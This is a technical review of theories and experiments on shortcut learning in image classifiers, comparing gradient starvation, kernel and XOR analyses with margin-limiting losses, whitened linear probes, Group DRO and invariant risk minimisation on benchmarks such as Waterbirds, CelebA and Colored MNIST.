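Once a network fits most images with one quickly learned feature, those images contribute little to the gradient, so the network may never learn the other features. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) argue that this is a leading cause of unbalanced feature learning under cross-entropy.

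They show the effect with two classes of points on a plane, which a curved boundary separates well. When they shifted the classes slightly, a straight line could just separate them too. The network then classified the points by their horizontal position alone. Its loss was close to zero, but its boundary ran very near some of the points. Training for longer, changing the optimiser and adding weight decay did not restore the curved boundary. The same cause produced both the reliance on one feature and the small input margin. A curved boundary would have had a larger margin, so this network did not share the tendency of linear models to find the boundary farthest from the points.

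The formal version treats a very wide network as a linear function of its weights. It divides the network's behaviour on the training images into separate directions, called features, each with a strength. One feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. Pezeshki and colleagues prove that this happens with cross-entropy and a little weight decay when there are two classes and two features of unequal strength, and the features overlap so little that each belongs almost entirely to its own training example.

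Puli and colleagues object to the last assumption. It implies that any two training images are nearly at right angles, meaning that the products of their matching entries add up to almost zero. In the linear dataset, two images with the same label and the same shortcut value give a sum of 10² + 1² = 101 plus a noise term that is positive about half the time, so the sum often exceeds 101. A penalty on the size of the logits still stopped the model from relying on the shortcut in this dataset. Equal margins can explain this, but the starvation theorem cannot.

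Pezeshki and colleagues also argue for that penalty without assuming that the images are nearly at right angles. Under weight decay, the strength of each image's pull depends on all the other images that share features with it. When the penalty replaces weight decay, the terms linking the images cancel, and each image's pull follows its own equation. These equations are identical, so every image ends up at the same margin. But the terms cancel only if the model has at least as many weights as images, and the illustration shows that such a model can have equal margins without using the stable feature.

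Hermann and colleagues criticise "strength" for a different reason, that it mixes up predictivity and availability. Relying on a strong feature is clearly a mistake only if its strength comes from availability. Starvation is also not always harmful. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that neglecting weaker features can prevent overfitting if the dominant one works equally well on the test images.

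### Kernel accounts

Other researchers study which patterns a network learns fastest. As a network gets wider, each weight needs to change less during training, until the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features. The neural tangent kernel then describes its training. For any two images, this function measures how much a small training step on one changes the output on the other.

The kernel's eigenfunctions are patterns of outputs across the images. Training fits each pattern independently of the others. Under squared error, the error remaining in a pattern is proportional to e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate, t is the training time and λ is the pattern's eigenvalue. If one pattern has ten times the eigenvalue of another, then by the time training has removed 99% of the error in the first, it has removed only 37% of the error in the second.

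Hermann and colleagues used this kernel to prove that two-layer linear networks have no bias towards available features, whereas networks with a ReLU, a nonlinear function that replaces negative numbers with zero, do. They conclude that the bias arises from nonlinear architectures. If so, a new loss would have to counteract the bias while leaving the architecture that produces it in place. The calculation assumes that the networks are very wide and that the examples in each cluster lie very close to its centre, and it approximates the ReLU kernel with a polynomial.

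*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* drops the assumption of tight clusters and finds that linear networks can also favour shortcuts. In its model, the images form clusters, such as waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land. Patterns tied to clusters with more images have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them sooner. They also keep more influence after training on squared error has finished. If the cluster centres are at right angles to one another and one unit from the origin, the size of the weight on a cluster's direction is

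weight = share of images ÷ (variance within clusters + share of images)

Suppose each of two classes has a large cluster with 45% of all the images and a small one with 5%. If the variance is 0.001, the weights are 0.998 and 0.980, so cluster size hardly matters. If the variance is 0.2, the weights are 0.69 and 0.20, and the model correctly classifies about 94% of the images in the large clusters but only 67% of those in the small ones.

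Equal weights would give 87% accuracy in both groups, but average accuracy would fall from 91% to 87%. The reliance on the larger clusters in this example is therefore not a failure of optimisation. When the clusters overlap, a linear model has to trade accuracy on one group against accuracy on the other, and the majority group counts for more in the average.

The paper then shows that as the logit penalty grows without limit, the boundary that cross-entropy produces approaches the one that squared error produces, which still favours the larger clusters. If the original loss is squared error, the penalty does not move the boundary. So limiting the margins need not remove a shortcut, and the drive towards larger margins cannot be its only cause. The cross-entropy result describes the limit, so it doesn't show how much a moderate penalty would help. In a small experiment with a two-layer ReLU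 network, a penalty of 1.0 was enough to bring the boundary close to that of squared error.

This does not contradict Theorem 2, which assumes variation in every direction. In Puli and colleagues' dataset, the stable feature equals the label in every image, so a model can also reduce squared error to zero by using that feature alone. Assuming a noiseless stable feature looks optimistic for photographs, because real objects vary in pose, size and lighting.

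The paper also tested a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and CelebA, and found that shortcut labels matched the kernel's leading patterns better than the true labels did. This is weaker support than it seems, because the researchers chose the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions, so they were bound to resemble something the network learned easily.

### Learning a task that needs two features together

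The accounts so far treat the model as linear, either in the pixels or in its weights. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analyse a two-layer ReLU network without that simplification. They train both layers with cross-entropy, using a new random batch of examples at each step.

Each example is a list of *d* numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they match, a rule called exclusive-or (XOR). Neither of these two numbers alone gives any information about the label. The third number is the shortcut, which agrees with the label in most examples. Each remaining number is set by a coin flip.

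Learning goes through three phases:

- In a very short opening phase, each neuron's weight on the shortcut takes the same sign as the neuron's effect on the output.
- The shortcut weights then grow exponentially. The XOR weights grow at a similar rate, but the shortcut gets a head start of a factor of about √*d* because it predicts the label without help from any other number. By the end of this phase, the network's answers on typical examples simply follow the shortcut.
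- For the rest of training, the majority examples have large margins and hardly pull on the weights. The shortcut weights grow more slowly, and the XOR weights almost stop growing.

The last phase is a form of gradient starvation, proved here for a network whose features change during training. The main theorem states that, after enough training steps for a similar network to learn XOR without a shortcut, accuracy tends to 100% on the majority group and 0% on the minority group as *d* grows.

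The theorem applies only when the minority share is far below 1/log(*d*). This bound shrinks towards zero as *d* grows, so the theorem does not cover a fixed share such as the 5% in Waterbirds. If minority examples are more common, their errors eventually outweigh the majority's weak influence, and the shortcut weights stop growing or start to shrink. In simulations with *d* = 100 and larger minority shares, some neurons began to learn XOR after about 500 steps while others kept the shortcut, and the network eventually classified both groups correctly.

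LaBonte and Muthukumar also give a formula for how long XOR takes to overtake the shortcut in an idealised network with one neuron. If the XOR weight starts at 0.001, then compared with a minority share of 10%, overtaking takes about 4.6 times as long at 1% and about 31 times as long at 0.1%. This suggests that a rare minority may delay learning of the stable feature rather than block it permanently, but they have not proved this for a full network.

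### Whether networks abandon shortcuts in time

Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, propose that weight decay eventually moves networks away from shortcuts. They assume that solutions based on shortcuts have larger weights than solutions based on stable features. Weight decay shrinks the squared norm by roughly a constant fraction at each step, so the time to get from one kind of solution to the other should be proportional to

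log(norm of shortcut solution ÷ norm of stable solution) ÷ (learning rate × weight decay)

The network should switch away from the shortcut, after a delay, only at intermediate levels of weight decay. With too little weight decay it should keep the shortcut, and with too much it should fail to learn at all.

Truong and Truong assume that the shortcut solution has the larger norm. Puli and colleagues prove the opposite for their linear model, in which stronger weight decay also worsens shortcut learning. Truong and Truong contradict their own assumption when they argue that training reaches the shortcut first, since they state there that the shortcut solution has the lower norm.

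The experiments on images give the theory little support. On CIFAR-10 pictures with coloured borders that matched the class 95% of the time, a small network trained with weak weight decay was 58% to 69% accurate on borderless pictures. Intermediate weight decay should have improved this, but accuracy was 55% to 58%. A ResNet-18 did show the predicted peak, at 78%, but in a test with a single random seed. The delay did not follow the formula. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy stayed between 7% and 9% across all settings, and on a CelebA task it fell slightly as weight decay increased. Truong and Truong attribute these failures to shortcut and stable solutions whose norms are not clearly separated. That may be right, but the theory then explains little about Waterbirds and CelebA, two of the standard tests.

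### What the accounts imply for a change of loss

The accounts give different reasons to expect a benefit from limiting output margins:

| Account | Expected effect of limiting output margins |
|---|---|
| Max-margin (Puli and colleagues) | Removes the shortcut if the stable feature is perfect and images outnumber weights |
| Gradient starvation (Pezeshki and colleagues) | Helps the network learn weaker features |
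| Variation within clusters (*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*) | Moves the boundary towards that of squared error, which can still favour the shortcut |
| XOR (LaBonte and Muthukumar) | Changes little early on; the analysis does not cover the later effect |
| Norm hierarchy (Truong and Truong) | No direct prediction, since the theory concerns weight decay |

The entry for XOR follows from how LaBonte and Muthukumar analyse early training. They replace the loss with a straight line that has the same slope at zero, for as long as the scores stay near zero. Any loss with that slope at zero would give the shortcut the same early advantage, however it treated large margins. A margin limit could therefore help the stable feature catch up later, but it would not stop the network from learning the shortcut first.

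Several other changes to the loss should make no difference after long enough training, at least in linear models that can separate the training images. Any loss that falls off exponentially at large margins leads to the same max-margin solution as cross-entropy. Cross-entropy with extra weight on the minority images also leads to that solution, whereas discarding some of the majority images can change it. Losses that fall off more slowly do not generally lead to the max-margin solution, and Puli and colleagues leave open whether they also favour shortcuts.

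Equal margins don't protect against the shortcut either if it agrees with the label in every training image, because it then gives every image the same margin, just as the stable feature does. After Truong and Truong trained a network on pictures with borders that always matched the class, it was 10% accurate on borderless pictures, the same as guessing.

Real image classifiers violate at least one assumption of each of these theories. Some of the theories treat a feature as a single entry in the input, but a bird's shape spans many pixels and looks different in every photograph. Kernel theories hold a network's features fixed, whereas ordinary training changes them. The max-margin result describes the limit of unlimited training, but engineers usually stop much sooner. Most of the theories also assume small random starting weights, while Sagawa and colleagues started their Waterbirds networks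 from weights already trained on ImageNet, which may have made both birds and backgrounds easy to extract.

The network in the XOR analysis gets new examples at every step, so it cannot memorise any of them, and its accuracy on the minority group falls towards zero even in training. The Waterbirds network sees the same images many times and memorises its minority group, so the max-margin account describes it better. The max-margin account is a poorer fit for the shortcut learning that Hermann and colleagues found under squared error.

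Making the stable feature more variable within each class, while keeping the shortcut equally reliable, could test the max-margin account against the kernel account. If margin maximisation is the main cause, a loss that limits margins should keep most of its advantage over cross-entropy. If variation within clusters is the main cause, that advantage should shrink as the variation grows.

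## Experiments with losses that limit margins

Several theories predict that a network will rely less on a shortcut if its loss stops rewarding ever larger output margins. Two research teams have built such losses and tested them on the standard datasets. The images, labels and network stay the same, and training needs no group labels, so little else changes besides the loss. However, these losses add settings to tune, and the size of the reported gains depends heavily on how the researchers tuned them.

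### Losses that rise again

Cross-entropy, log(1 + e^(−m)), keeps falling as the output margin *m* grows. Spectral decoupling, which Pezeshki and colleagues proposed, adds a penalty on the square of the network's score, *s*:

loss = log(1 + e^(−m)) + (λ/2) × s²

The coefficient λ sets the strength of the penalty. In a two-class problem, s² equals m², so the loss is lowest where the cross-entropy gradient, of size 1/(1 + e^m), cancels the penalty gradient, of size λm. With λ at 0.1, this margin is about 1.63.

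Puli and colleagues treat spectral decoupling as one member of a family that they call margin control, and add three more:

- Marg-log penalises the logarithm of 1 + s² instead of s², which is gentler on large margins.
- Sigma-stitch is identical to cross-entropy up to a chosen margin *u*. Past that point it uses 2u − m in place of *m*, so the curve climbs back up as a mirror image.
- Sigma-damp shrinks the margin before applying cross-entropy. It replaces *m* with m × (1 − σ(m/T)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) rises from 0 to 1 and *T* sets the scale.

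The target margin for sigma-damp is the raw margin m at which the damped margin peaks. If *x* is m/T, the damped margin is T × x/(1 + e^x). Its slope is zero when 1 + e^x = x × e^x, or equivalently e^(−x) = x − 1, which gives *x* ≈ 1.278. The loss is therefore lowest at a raw margin of about 1.278T, where the damped margin is T × e^(−x) = T × (x − 1), or about 0.278T. The main text of the paper gives 0.278T for both, which understates the target margin by more than a factor of four. The version in the appendix, which the team used for its image experiments, has the right factor.

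The table shows each loss with λ, *u* and *T* set to 0.1, 1 and 1.

| Output margin | Cross-entropy | Spectral decoupling | Marg-log | Sigma-stitch | Sigma-damp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.363 | 0.383 | 0.313 | 0.568 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.327 | 0.288 | 0.693 | 0.581 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 1.802 | 0.364 | 4.018 | 0.686 |
| 12 | 0.000 | 7.200 | 0.498 | 10.000 | 0.693 |

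All four losses eventually rise as the margin grows, but at very different rates. Spectral decoupling and sigma-stitch push strongly against overconfident answers. Sigma-damp levels off at 0.693, so it barely pulls back an image whose margin is far above the target.

On Puli and colleagues' synthetic dataset, the small neural network that had failed with cross-entropy reached 100% test accuracy with each of the four losses. The losses worked in this example even though the proof that equal margins force a model to rely on the stable feature does not cover a network with more weights (about 20,000) than training examples (3,000).

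### Coloured digits

On Colored MNIST, Pezeshki and colleagues merged the two training sets and trained one network with cross-entropy and another with spectral decoupling. On test images with the colours mostly reversed, the cross-entropy network reached 23.7% accuracy and the spectral decoupling network reached 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network given images without colour.

This result depended on information from the test set, because colour predicts the training labels better than the digit does, and nothing in the merged images marks colour as the cue to avoid. The researchers say openly that they chose the settings by test accuracy, and they did the same for the methods they compared. The selected penalty was 0.00002, switched on after 450 of 2,000 training steps. Validation images coloured like the training images would probably have led them to reject this network, because it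 got only 70.0% of its training images right and colour alone gets 85%. They noticed that ordinary overfitting began at about step 450, which might offer a way to choose the step without test images.

Another test used coloured images with the digits removed, where the colour pointed to the wrong label about 90% of the time. The network trained with cross-entropy and the one trained with spectral decoupling both scored 9.4%, so both had learned to use colour. The spectral decoupling network was less confident, with the entropy of its predictions (zero for complete certainty) averaging 0.41, compared with 0.00 for the cross-entropy network. When the digits were put back, the cross-entropy network scored 23.9% and the spectral decoupling network scored 67.2%. The penalty had therefore left the shortcut in place but kept colour's contribution to the score small enough for the digit's shape to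 outweigh it.

If a digit is smudged or half hidden, its shape contributes less to the network's output, and the network may again classify it by colour. Accuracy on clear test images would not reveal this.

### Faces and birds

Pezeshki and colleagues' other shortcut experiment used CelebA. Over ten runs, worst-group accuracy rose from 40.35% with cross-entropy to 83.24% with spectral decoupling, and average accuracy fell from 94.61% to 91.64%.

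About 85% of the training photographs show dark hair, so here they changed the formula above to penalise (s − γ)² instead of s², and gave each class its own penalty strength and target γ. They chose the four values that gave the best worst-group performance: a strength of 0.088 and a target of 0.44 for dark hair, and a strength of 0.012 and a target of 2.5 for blond hair.

If positive scores mean "blond", as in the published formula, both targets lie on the blond side of zero. The penalty then limits the margins and also pushes the network towards predicting "blond" more often. Cross-entropy training gives the lowest accuracy on blond men, and a push towards "blond" would raise accuracy on that group even if the network relied on gender as much as before. The experiment does not separate this effect from the effect of limiting the margins.

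Puli and colleagues repeated the comparison with all four losses on CelebA and Waterbirds, starting from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. In one version, they used group labels on the validation images to choose the settings and when to stop training. In the other, they used no group labels and made these choices by average accuracy over the two classes. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test images, averaged over two random seeds.

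| | Waterbirds, group labels guide the choice | Waterbirds, no group labels | CelebA, group labels guide the choice | CelebA, no group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 70.8% | 69.1% | 72.8% | 57.5% |
| Spectral decoupling | 80.5% | 78.7% | 81.4% | 70.3% |
| Marg-log | 78.2% | 77.9% | 82.8% | 74.2% |
| Sigma-damp | 78.6% | 74.8% | 79.4% | 70.8% |
| Sigma-stitch | 75.9% | 74.5% | 81.1% | 76.7% |

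All four new losses beat cross-entropy in every column. With group labels, the best loss gains about 10 points on each dataset. But the best loss differs from column to column, and nobody could have known in advance which to choose, so the average gain over the four losses is a fairer guide. With group labels, that average is about 7 points on Waterbirds and 8 on CelebA. Without them, it is about 7 on Waterbirds and 15 on CelebA.

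The second version is more relevant to an engineer who doesn't know what the shortcut is. It isn't entirely free of such knowledge, because one of the candidate targets for spectral decoupling was 2.5, which Pezeshki and colleagues had found by tuning for the worst group. Still, the gains in this version are encouraging, and they required no extra computation per pass through the data.

I would put less weight on the exact sizes of the gains, for three reasons that have little to do with shortcuts.

 

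Puli and colleagues tried eight combinations of learning rate and weight decay for cross-entropy. For each new loss, they tried the same eight combinations with every setting specific to that loss, which gave 24 to 96 candidates per loss. The new losses therefore had more chances to do well by luck.

The new losses also had class-specific settings that favoured the rarer class, and cross-entropy did not. Cross-entropy with extra weight on the rarer class would have been a better comparison.

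Finally, each result comes from only two runs. On CelebA, the standard deviation for cross-entropy was 9.4 points, so its two runs differed by at least 13 points and the better one scored at least 79%. Much of the 10-point gain is therefore due to one poor cross-entropy run. The Waterbirds results varied less, with standard deviations of 2.4 points for cross-entropy and 1.4 for spectral decoupling.

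Accuracy on CelebA is also limited to well below 100%, because some of its labels are wrong. When Puli and colleagues trained a network with sigma-damp on equal numbers of images from every group, which removes the shortcut, its worst-group accuracy was 89%. Many of its apparent errors were photographs of blond people labeled "not blond".

### Learning rate and weight decay

Cross-entropy scored 40% on CelebA in one paper and 73% in the other, with the same kind of network. Pezeshki and colleagues followed the set-up of Sagawa and colleagues, and their baseline came out close to the 41.1% in that earlier work. Puli and colleagues searched for the learning rate, weight decay and stopping point that gave the best worst-group accuracy on validation images. This changes the apparent benefit of spectral decoupling a great deal:

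| CelebA comparison | Cross-entropy | Spectral decoupling | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pezeshki and colleagues | 40.4% | 83.2% | 42.9 points |
| Puli and colleagues, group labels guide the choice | 72.8% | 81.4% | 8.6 points |
| Puli and colleagues, no group labels | 57.5% | 70.3% | 12.8 points |

The two teams mostly agree on how well spectral decoupling can perform when group labels guide its tuning, but they disagree about what to compare it with. Most of the 43-point gain disappears when group labels also guide the tuning of cross-entropy.

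However, cross-entropy exceeded 60% on CelebA with only two of the eight combinations of settings, while each of the new losses exceeded 70% with all eight, after the researchers had tuned that loss's own settings. So a practical advantage of the new losses may be that they depend less on choosing a good combination.

Puli and colleagues think that a high learning rate and strong weight decay work by imitating margin control. They think large steps and strong decay make training too unstable for the margins to grow. The best cross-entropy run peaked after 13 passes through the data, when its average loss was about 0.4 in both the majority and minority groups. An image with that loss has a margin of only about 0.7. In a run with a lower learning rate, the minority group had a clearly higher loss than the majority, and worst-group accuracy was 20 points lower than in the best run.

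Barsbey and colleagues tested this idea on other data, and their results contradicted it. They divided the average loss on majority images by the average loss on minority images. If high learning rates equalised the margins, this ratio should move towards 1. On their version of Colored MNIST, it was 0.0039 with a low learning rate and 0.0034 with a high one. On Double MNIST, where each image holds two digits and the brighter one is the shortcut, it fell from 0.0095 to 0.0000074. The high learning rates still gave better accuracy when the shortcut no longer predicted the label, so equal margins can't be the reason in those cases.

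The learning rate can affect accuracy enough to obscure differences between losses. Across Barsbey and colleagues' experiments, changing the learning rate alone changed accuracy by up to about 50 percentage points. On Colored MNIST, the gap between the best and worst learning rates was about 4 points for a fully connected network, 23 for a ResNet-18 and 31 for a ResNet-50. A trial that tunes the learning rate for a new loss but not for cross-entropy could therefore report a large improvement even if the new loss has no effect.

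### Adversarial changes and hidden gradients

Limiting output margins might also move the decision boundary farther from the images. Pezeshki and colleagues saw this in their two-dimensional example, where the boundary can be plotted. Spectral decoupling restored the curved boundary and left a wider gap on both sides.

The experiments on photographs had to rely on an attack. A small convolutional network was trained on CIFAR-10, and the test images were altered by projected gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts an image to raise the loss while keeping the total change within a limit. Accuracy on the altered images was 30.1% with cross-entropy and 67.7% with spectral decoupling. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the figures were 14.3% and 24.9%. Accuracy on unaltered images did not fall in either case.

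The penalty may have produced the 38-point gain by moving the boundary farther from the images, which would be remarkable with no trade-off, or by making the boundary harder for the attack to find. Dividing every score by ten would not have the second effect, because the gradient would keep its direction and many attacks use only the direction. But a penalty on the scores can also change the shape of the function. If a score stays at exactly 1 for a short distance around an image and then drops steeply to −1, the gradient at the image is zero, so the attack has no direction to follow even though the boundary is close.

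Pezeshki and colleagues chose the penalty strength with the best average of ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack, which adds to the doubt. This criterion rewards any setting that makes the attack fail, whether because the boundary is far away or because the search misses a nearby one. Attacks with many random starting points, attacks that use no gradients, and adversarial images made for a different network would help distinguish these two causes. Until spectral decoupling has passed such tests, the 67.7% is best read as an upper limit on its accuracy under changes of that size.

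These experiments concern small changes to pixels and give no evidence about shifted or rotated objects. The earlier comparisons of the two kinds of brittleness give little reason to expect that limiting margins would help with shifts or rotations.

### Squared error, label smoothing and focal loss

Some older losses also limit margins, although their inventors designed them for other purposes. Squared error is the simplest. With labels of +1 and −1, it equals (1 − m)², where m is the margin, so it is lowest at m = 1 and rises on either side.

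But Hermann and colleagues found that networks trained with it still learn shortcuts. The analysis in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* implies that networks trained with spectral decoupling would also learn them if the penalty were very strong. The trials on CelebA and Waterbirds don't conflict with this, because they used moderate penalties.

Pezeshki and colleagues also note that squared error requires someone to choose a target, which is difficult because some photographs of a cat contain stronger evidence of a cat than others. The same objection applies to any loss that favors equal margins. A network may have to become more confident than it should about a blurred bird in order to match its margin on a clear one, and it could easily find the extra evidence in the background.

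Label smoothing replaces the target probability of 1 for the correct class with something slightly lower, such as 0.95. In a two-class problem this is the same as adding a penalty proportional to the margin:

loss = log(1 + e^(−m)) + 0.05 × m

With targets of 0.95 and 0.05, the label smoothing loss is lowest at a margin of log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94. Its formula therefore puts it in the same family as marg-log and spectral decoupling, with a penalty that grows faster than marg-log's and more slowly than spectral decoupling's. Neither Puli and colleagues nor Barsbey and colleagues included label smoothing in their comparisons. Results for the related losses depended so much on tuning that the formula alone is a poor basis for predicting label smoothing's worst-group accuracy.

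Focal loss multiplies cross-entropy by (1 − p)^γ, where *p* is the probability of the correct class and γ is a setting, often 2. This increases the loss on hard images relative to easy ones, but it does not limit margins, because the loss keeps decreasing as the margin grows. For example, a minority image with a margin of −2 has about 17 times the loss of a majority image with a margin of 2 under cross-entropy, and about 900 times under focal loss with γ at 2.

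Barsbey and colleagues attribute a similar effect to high learning rates, which also make the minority images dominate the loss. They compared focal loss with high learning rates on a ResNet-18, varying γ in one set of runs and the learning rate in another. They measured accuracy without the shortcut, use of the stable feature, and how much of the network they could delete without harm. Across the three measures together, high learning rates did at least as well as focal loss. Focal loss also has little left to emphasise if the network has already memorised the minority images, because their loss is then close to zero too.

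### The same penalty on the last layer

A more recent study, *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026), avoids several of the problems with the CelebA and Waterbirds trials, but it tests a close relative of spectral decoupling, and only on the last layer. The researchers took networks already trained on each task, kept their features fixed, "whitened" those features and trained a new last layer on them. Whitening centres the features, removes the correlations between them and rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction.

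Ordinary weight decay penalises the squared weights. If the features vary with a variance of 100 along one direction and 1 along another, the first direction needs only a tenth of the weight to have the same effect on the scores, so its penalty is a hundredth as large. Weight decay therefore favours whatever varies most, which may well be the background. Whitening removes this preference. A penalty on the squared scores also removes it, because it depends on the effect on the scores and not on the weight that produced it. Holstege and colleagues prove that for a linear model with centred features and a target of zero, spectral decoupling is exactly the same as ordinary weight decay on whitened features.

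With a ResNet-50 and ten random seeds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 points. It also gave a statistically significant improvement on CelebA. This comparison was fairer than the earlier ones because both versions weighted the two classes equally and chose from the same 24 strengths of weight decay without using group labels. The results were similar with a vision transformer, though over only three seeds. On a language task where the shortcut was the presence of words such as "not", whitening made no significant difference, perhaps because that cue did not match the directions in which the features varied most.

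The Waterbirds result also bears on the theory of gradient starvation. A new last layer can only use features that the network already has, and this network had learned its features through ordinary training with cross-entropy. It must therefore have learned a good deal about the birds themselves, which its original last layer used poorly. That fits the coloured digits, where the penalty changed how much colour counted without removing it. It fits less well with the idea that the shortcut had stopped the network from learning anything else. Pretraining on ImageNet probably helped, since it gives a network many features of birds before it sees any Waterbirds images.

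Whitening has a limit, as the kernel theories suggest it would. Holstege and colleagues derive how much a whitened linear model relies on each feature when the shortcut agrees with the label 90% of the time. Both features are centred on +1 or −1 and are equally noisy, and there are very many images and even more noise entries. The table follows from their formula.

| Standard deviation of each feature around its centre | Influence of the shortcut, relative to the stable feature |
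|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 1.0 | 59% |

When the stable feature is nearly perfect, the model barely uses the shortcut. As both features become noisier, it uses the shortcut more. Some of this increase is justified, because the shortcut adds information when the stable feature is noisy. But the pattern suggests that a penalty on the scores should help most where the object is easy to recognise, and least where photographs are dark, cluttered or ambiguous.

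The formula also assumes that the total noise in each image stays fixed as the number of images grows. In the earlier illustration, which had far more noise (3,000 noise entries for 1,000 images), a model with equal margins still followed the shortcut. In Holstege and colleagues' simulations, plain whitening did badly when the number of noise entries was close to the number of images, because it magnified faint noise that the model could then use to memorise labels. Their main results use a corrected version that magnifies the faintest directions less.

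It is unclear how much a penalty on the scores adds when it acts on the whole network during training. To find out, one would have to compare spectral decoupling with cross-entropy using the same class weights, equally thorough searches over learning rates and other settings, and many more than two seeds. Training a whitened last layer on each network afterwards would show whether the penalty had improved the features or only how the last layer combines them.

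## Experiments with losses that use groups or environments

The margin-limiting losses apply the same formula to every image, whether or not the shortcut misleads the network on it. A loss can instead give more weight to the images that contradict the shortcut, if engineers know or can guess which ones they are. Such losses have reached some of the highest worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds and CelebA. But engineers can also use knowledge of the groups without changing the loss, for example by balancing the training data.

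### Minimising the worst group's loss

In standard training on Waterbirds, the 56 waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the images in the average. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) instead minimises the average cross-entropy of whichever group has the highest:

loss = maximum over groups of (average cross-entropy within the group)

An earlier algorithm switched to the worst group at every step, which Sagawa and colleagues found could be unstable. Their version keeps a weight for each group. At every step, it multiplies each weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a step size, and rescales the weights so that they add up to one. Gradient descent then takes a step on the weighted loss. Here is one reweighting step with invented losses and η set to 0.5:

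| Group | Old weight | Loss | Multiplier | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 0.25 | 0.1 | 1.05 | 0.17 |
| Landbird on water | 0.25 | 0.8 | 1.49 | 0.23 |
| Waterbird on land | 0.25 | 2.0 | 2.72 | 0.43 |
| Waterbird on water | 0.25 | 0.2 | 1.11 | 0.17 |

After this step, each of the 56 waterbirds on land counts about 160 times as much as each of the 3,498 landbirds on land. If the loss for waterbirds on land then falls below the other groups' losses, that group's weight shrinks again.

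The group weights have little effect once the network has memorised the training set. Every group's loss is then close to zero, so the average and maximum losses are both near their minimum. Sagawa and colleagues therefore prevented memorisation, either by making weight decay 1,000 to 10,000 times as strong as usual or by stopping training early. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test images.

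| | Waterbirds, standard loss | Waterbirds, Group DRO | CelebA, standard loss | CelebA, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong weight decay | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Regularisation helped Group DRO and hurt standard training. A network that cannot fit every image must misclassify some, and the average loss is lowest when those come from a small group. With strong weight decay, training accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group was only 35.7% under the standard loss, compared with 97.5% under Group DRO. This explanation fits the CelebA results better than the Waterbirds results, where Group DRO gained 17 points even with the usual settings.

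Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and testing. In the Waterbirds network with strong weight decay, the drop was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. To compensate, Sagawa and colleagues added *C*/√*n* to each group's loss, where *n* is the number of images in the group. With *C* = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss for waterbirds on land and 0.03 to the loss for landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

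### Penalties that compare environments

Labelling groups requires knowing what the shortcut is. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) needs only a record of which environment each image came from. An environment is a set of images collected under the same conditions, such as in one country or one hospital. IRM looks for features for which the same last layer works best in every environment. A shortcut should fail this test because its link to the label varies between environments.

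Checking every possible last layer is impractical, so *Invariant Risk Minimization* proposes a simpler penalty. It imagines multiplying all the network's scores by a number *w*, which is fixed at 1, and computes how quickly each environment's loss would change if *w* moved:

objective = sum over environments of [loss + λ × (slope of the loss at *w* = 1)²]

If the slope is not zero, larger or smaller scores would lower the loss in that environment. In the two training sets of Colored MNIST, colour matches 80% and 90% of the labels, and the digit matches 75% in both. Suppose one classifier uses only colour and another uses only the digit, each with the scores that minimise its average cross-entropy over the two sets.

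| | Loss, first set | Loss, second set | Slopes | Total without penalty | Total with λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 0.509 | 0.336 | +0.087 and −0.087 | 0.845 | 1.146 |
| Digit only | 0.562 | 0.562 | 0 and 0 | 1.125 | 1.125 |

Adding the penalty makes the digit classifier's total loss lower than the colour classifier's. In the paper's experiment, IRM reached 66.9% accuracy on the test images with mostly reversed colours, compared with 17.1% for standard training.

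Reweighting the two environments could not achieve this, because colour agrees with the label in at least 80% of the images in any mixture, so it always predicts the label better than the digit does. Group labels are more useful than environment labels here, because an engineer who knows each image's colour can weight the images so that colour agrees with the label only half the time.

Risk extrapolation, which Krueger and colleagues proposed in 2021, uses a simpler penalty on the differences between the environments' losses:

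objective = sum of the environments' losses + β × variance of those losses

The colour classifier's losses have a variance of about 0.0075, so a β of 100 adds 0.75 to its total loss and nothing to the digit classifier's. But equal losses are an unreliable sign that a network uses the right features. If one hospital's images are blurrier than another's, even a network that relies only on the disease will have unequal losses, and the penalty will increase its total loss. *ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) reports that risk extrapolation scored 74.3% and standard training 75.9% on NICO, a collection of animal photographs in varied settings.

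The theoretical objections to IRM are serious. *Invariant Risk Minimization* proves that the features of a linear model will carry over to new environments if there are more than *d* − *r* + *d*/*r* suitably varied training environments, where *d* is the number of inputs and *r* is the number of independent features the model keeps. For a model with 100 inputs that keeps 10 features, the proof requires more than 100 environments. Two were enough for the coloured digits, but the paper has no corresponding proof for nonlinear networks.

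Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) showed in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* that a nonlinear model can nearly satisfy the IRM conditions in training and still fail badly when the test images differ enough from the training images, which is the situation IRM was designed for. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), Kamath and colleagues found that a model trained with the IRM penalty used in practice can learn the wrong rule even on simple problems similar to the coloured digits, and can do worse than one trained in the standard way.

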